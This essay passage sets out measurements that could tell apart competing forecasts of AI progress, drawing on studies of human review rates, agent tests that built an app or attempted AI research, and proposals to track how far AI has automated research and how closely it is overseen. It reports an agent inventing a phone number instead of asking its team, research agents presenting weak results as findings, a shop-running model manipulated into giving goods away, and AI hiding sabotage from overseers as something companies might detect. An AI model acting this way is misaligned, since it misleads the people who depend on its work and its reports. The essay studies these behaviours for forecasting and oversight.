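
### What each view predicts

In their joint statement in Asterisk, the people behind *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" called for measurements that could distinguish their two futures before either arrives, and said they were working on some together. Catalini and colleagues' view adds a third possibility. The table gives predictions that follow from each view's reasoning, though its proponents haven't stated all of them in this form:

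| Measurement | Errors keep people supervising | Supervision ends when AI is reliable | Firms drop supervision too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human minutes per unit of work, at fixed difficulty | Fall slowly, at a different pace in each sector | Fall towards zero in job after job | Fall quickly, even where errors are still common |
| Share of work people must review to reach a fixed reliability | Falls slowly and stays high where mistakes are costly | Falls towards zero | Stays high, but firms review less than this |
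| Losses after a firm removes its checkers | Rise, mostly for the firm itself | Stay low | Rise, mostly for outsiders or years later |
| Price of insuring unchecked work | Stays well above the price for checked work | Falls close to the price for checked work | Stays high if the policy covers harm to outsiders |
| Firms that bring checkers back | Common, soon after losses appear | Rare | Rare until a court, regulator or disaster forces them |
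| Supervisors' hours and wages | Hours grow and skilled supervisors earn good pay | Both may rise at first, then demand collapses | Hours fall while errors are frequent, and fewer people learn to check |
| Success in new settings without fresh validation | Poor | Good | Uneven, but firms go ahead anyway |

No single row is enough to tell all three views apart. If human minutes fall, either the second or the third view could be right, and only the losses that follow would show which. If losses rise, either the first or the third could be right, and those two differ over who bears the losses and whether the firm responds.

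The tasks in the first row must stay equally difficult over time because firms give harder work to better AI. An accounting firm could keep 200 reconciliations from 2026 and have its staff check each new model's attempts at them. If the average check fell from 12 minutes to two, the newer model would need much less supervision on that work, even if the firm's total checking hours had doubled because it now used AI for mergers as well. The firm would have to keep the 200 cases secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

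A firm could use insurance prices to estimate what a check is worth. For the $400 job, an insurer that knew the error and catch rates would charge $6.40 less for checked work at an error rate of 2% and $3.20 less at 1%, before its own costs and profit. The firm could compare this discount with the $5 cost of a check instead of measuring the error rate itself. But an insurer needs many past claims to set such prices, and the discount would not reflect harm to outsiders if the policy excluded it.

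The last row concerns the central disagreement over how AI learns. One reader of the joint statement asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they thought it very unlikely that AI could learn complex travel booking from ten examples instead of 10,000. Researchers could measure how many examples a system needs by putting it into an unfamiliar company and counting the corrected cases it takes for its error rate to fall below break-even. A count of ten would favour *AI 2027*, while 10,000 would favour Narayanan and Kapoor wherever mistakes are expensive.

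### Review needed to reach a fixed reliability

Researchers have begun to make the measurement in the second row. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence level for each system, below which a person would review the answer, and tested that rule on the other half. The reliability of the person and the AI together is

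*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *c* is the share of answers that nobody reviews, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. A system qualified at the 76% target only if the lower limit of the researchers' estimate, at 95% confidence, was at least 76%.

The two almost equally accurate systems in the evidence on human checkers were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The published figures imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. A hospital with 1,000 cases would review 96 fewer with Sonnet 5 and get slightly better results.

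The share of answers that needed review varied widely across the 16 systems. It was 21.3% for GPT-5.5 and 67.7% for Kimi-K2.7-Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and the procedure found no suitable cut-off short of reviewing everything. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, 10.9%, and its average was just above the target, but it didn't qualify because its lower limit was 72.5%.

However, comparing systems at only one target can mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and had more informative confidence ratings, yet it needed almost twice as much review. Its nearest usable cut-off gave 87% reliability, far above the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

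Nobody reviewed the answers in this study, and the researchers assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. GPT-5.4 would have failed to qualify if the true figure were below 80.5%, and Sonnet 5 if it were below 67.7%. If 60% of the answers sent for review were already right, a reviewer who corrected half of the wrong ones and left the right ones unchanged would reach 80%, just short of what GPT-5.4 needed. Many people in the experiments on human checkers found fewer than half of the errors.

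The 76% target is also low, since it allows almost one answer in four to be wrong. At a target of 85%, people had to review more than 90% of each system's answers. For these systems and this work, Narayanan and Kapoor are clearly right that people are still needed. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. Repeating it on the same kind of cases with each new generation of models would show how fast the need for review falls. The method stops working once the AI is right more often than its reviewers, because more review then makes the results worse.

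### An app with one avoidable intervention

Another approach is to give an agent one long, realistic job and record when people have to help. CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is a project by 17 researchers with differing expectations of AI, including Narayanan and Kapoor. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes CRUX's first test, in which an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

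The agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The team counted one avoidable intervention, when the agent couldn't find login details it had already received. The team also had to approve publication, because Apple requires a person to do so.

The agent made other mistakes without anyone intervening. It invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking the team for one, and Apple approved the app anyway. A sound switch in the app doesn't work, and a screenshot in the store had formatting errors. A count of interventions therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed in time. The same problem affects Anthropic's figures on how often its staff intervene, because fewer interventions can mean better work or less attentive staff.

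Before the test began, people also spent about eight hours setting up the agent's computer, accounts and permissions, more than ten times as long as the agent spent on the app. If they used the same set-up for 1,000 apps, it would take 29 seconds of human work per app. Human minutes per unit therefore depend on the number of units as well as on the AI. Because apps could be mass-produced this way, the team warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and most of the rest was spent on the agent checking whether Apple had made a decision.

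One success is weak evidence of reliability. By the usual statistical standard, it rules out only success rates below 5%. Kapoor and colleagues designed the project to test capability and give others early warning of what agents can do under good conditions, with people helping them past incidental obstacles. To measure reliability, the team would have to repeat the job many times without dry runs or help, which would be expensive for tasks that last days.

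An older experiment in their survey shows why success in one setting isn't enough. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The first version lost money through poor planning and excessive discounts. A later one reported a profit every week, but customers trying to trick it were, in effect, a new setting, and journalists at the Wall Street Journal manipulated it into giving away everything in the shop.

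### Research that its original authors rejected

The same project then tested whether agents could do AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the model and additional computing power for experiments. The findings weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look them up. For each question, an original author graded the agent's paper.

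The agents did all the engineering without human help. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The team intervened to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

Both authors nevertheless rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too soon and presented the weak negative results as findings. One agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

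A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying a new approach. The reviews matter for the *AI 2027* account of how AI becomes reliable, which assumes that models can learn from their own judgement of work that is hard to check. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use them to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

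If we counted only interventions, the research agents would seem almost as independent as the agent that published the app. They differed in the quality of their work, which only an expert could judge in this case. Studies that measure human involvement therefore also need to measure quality, especially for work without an answer key.

The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. To check whether the agents' software had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool. The model found a more realistic dataset but otherwise failed in much the same way, and it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

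Both camps can accept these results. *AI 2027* also has agents take over coding before they can choose good research directions. The camps disagree about how long it will take agents to choose directions well. The team plans to test newer models on more papers. Those tests would favour Kokotajlo and his colleagues if the original authors began to accept most of the agents' papers within a year or two, and Narayanan and Kapoor if the engineering kept improving while the papers failed for the same reasons.

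### What companies know but don't publish

Outsiders have to run such tests partly because AI companies keep much of the best evidence to themselves. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measurements of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether supervision is keeping up. They are particularly interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between the supervision that the research needs and the supervision it gets. They don't report results, but they assess how easily a company could collect each figure and how reluctant it might be to share it:

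| Information | Does the company have it? | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for each activity | Probably, in detail, to control costs | High |
| Number and seniority of researchers in each team | Yes, in personnel records | Moderate to high |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | Yes, though perhaps not in one list | Moderate to high |
| AI's part in major decisions | Only if it surveys staff | High |
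| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Only if it labels and tracks that work | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Only if it has a way to detect them | Moderate to high |
| Time that researchers spend checking AI | Only if it installs tracking software | Low to moderate |

The record of defects would be the most useful for this debate, because it could supply both the error rate and the catch rate. Suppose a company lets 1,000 pieces of AI-written code through without review and later finds defects in 40 of them. It has people review another 1,000, and eight defective pieces still get through. The reviewers then caught about 80% of the defects. The company would have to choose at random which code to review, because reviewers who were sent the riskiest code would look worse than they were. It would also have to search both groups equally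 hard, since it can only count the defects that someone finds.

Lists of permissions are easier to compile but may not match practice. A rule might require a person to approve every change to a live system, but that person might approve each one without reading it. Chan and colleagues list this as a limitation, and add that companies could understate how much they have automated for fear of government intervention. A company that sells AI agents also has a reason to overstate its automation. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, and that outside organisations check the figures.

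*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. The report, which language models largely drafted under human direction, describes a collective action problem. AI companies are best placed to track how far they have automated their own research, but each may hesitate to share its figures first because of competitors and regulators. Outside estimates would be far less reliable.

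Better data might not end the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people with different assumptions about how AI research works can read the same figures differently. Suppose AI does 90% of a laboratory's work in almost no time and people do the remaining 10% at their usual pace. Research is then ten times as fast as before. If AI then takes on half of the remaining work, the automated share rises only from 90% to 95%, but the speed doubles to 20 times the original. At 90%, someone who expects people to keep the last tasks would see a plateau, while someone who expects AI to take them over would see the start of a rapid acceleration.

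The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which results would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues propose that forecasters who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. For the second condition, the two sides would need to define what counts as half. For example, the 46% success rate that OpenAI reported for October covers only tasks its researchers chose to hand over, so AI could be doing a much larger or smaller share of all the company's research.
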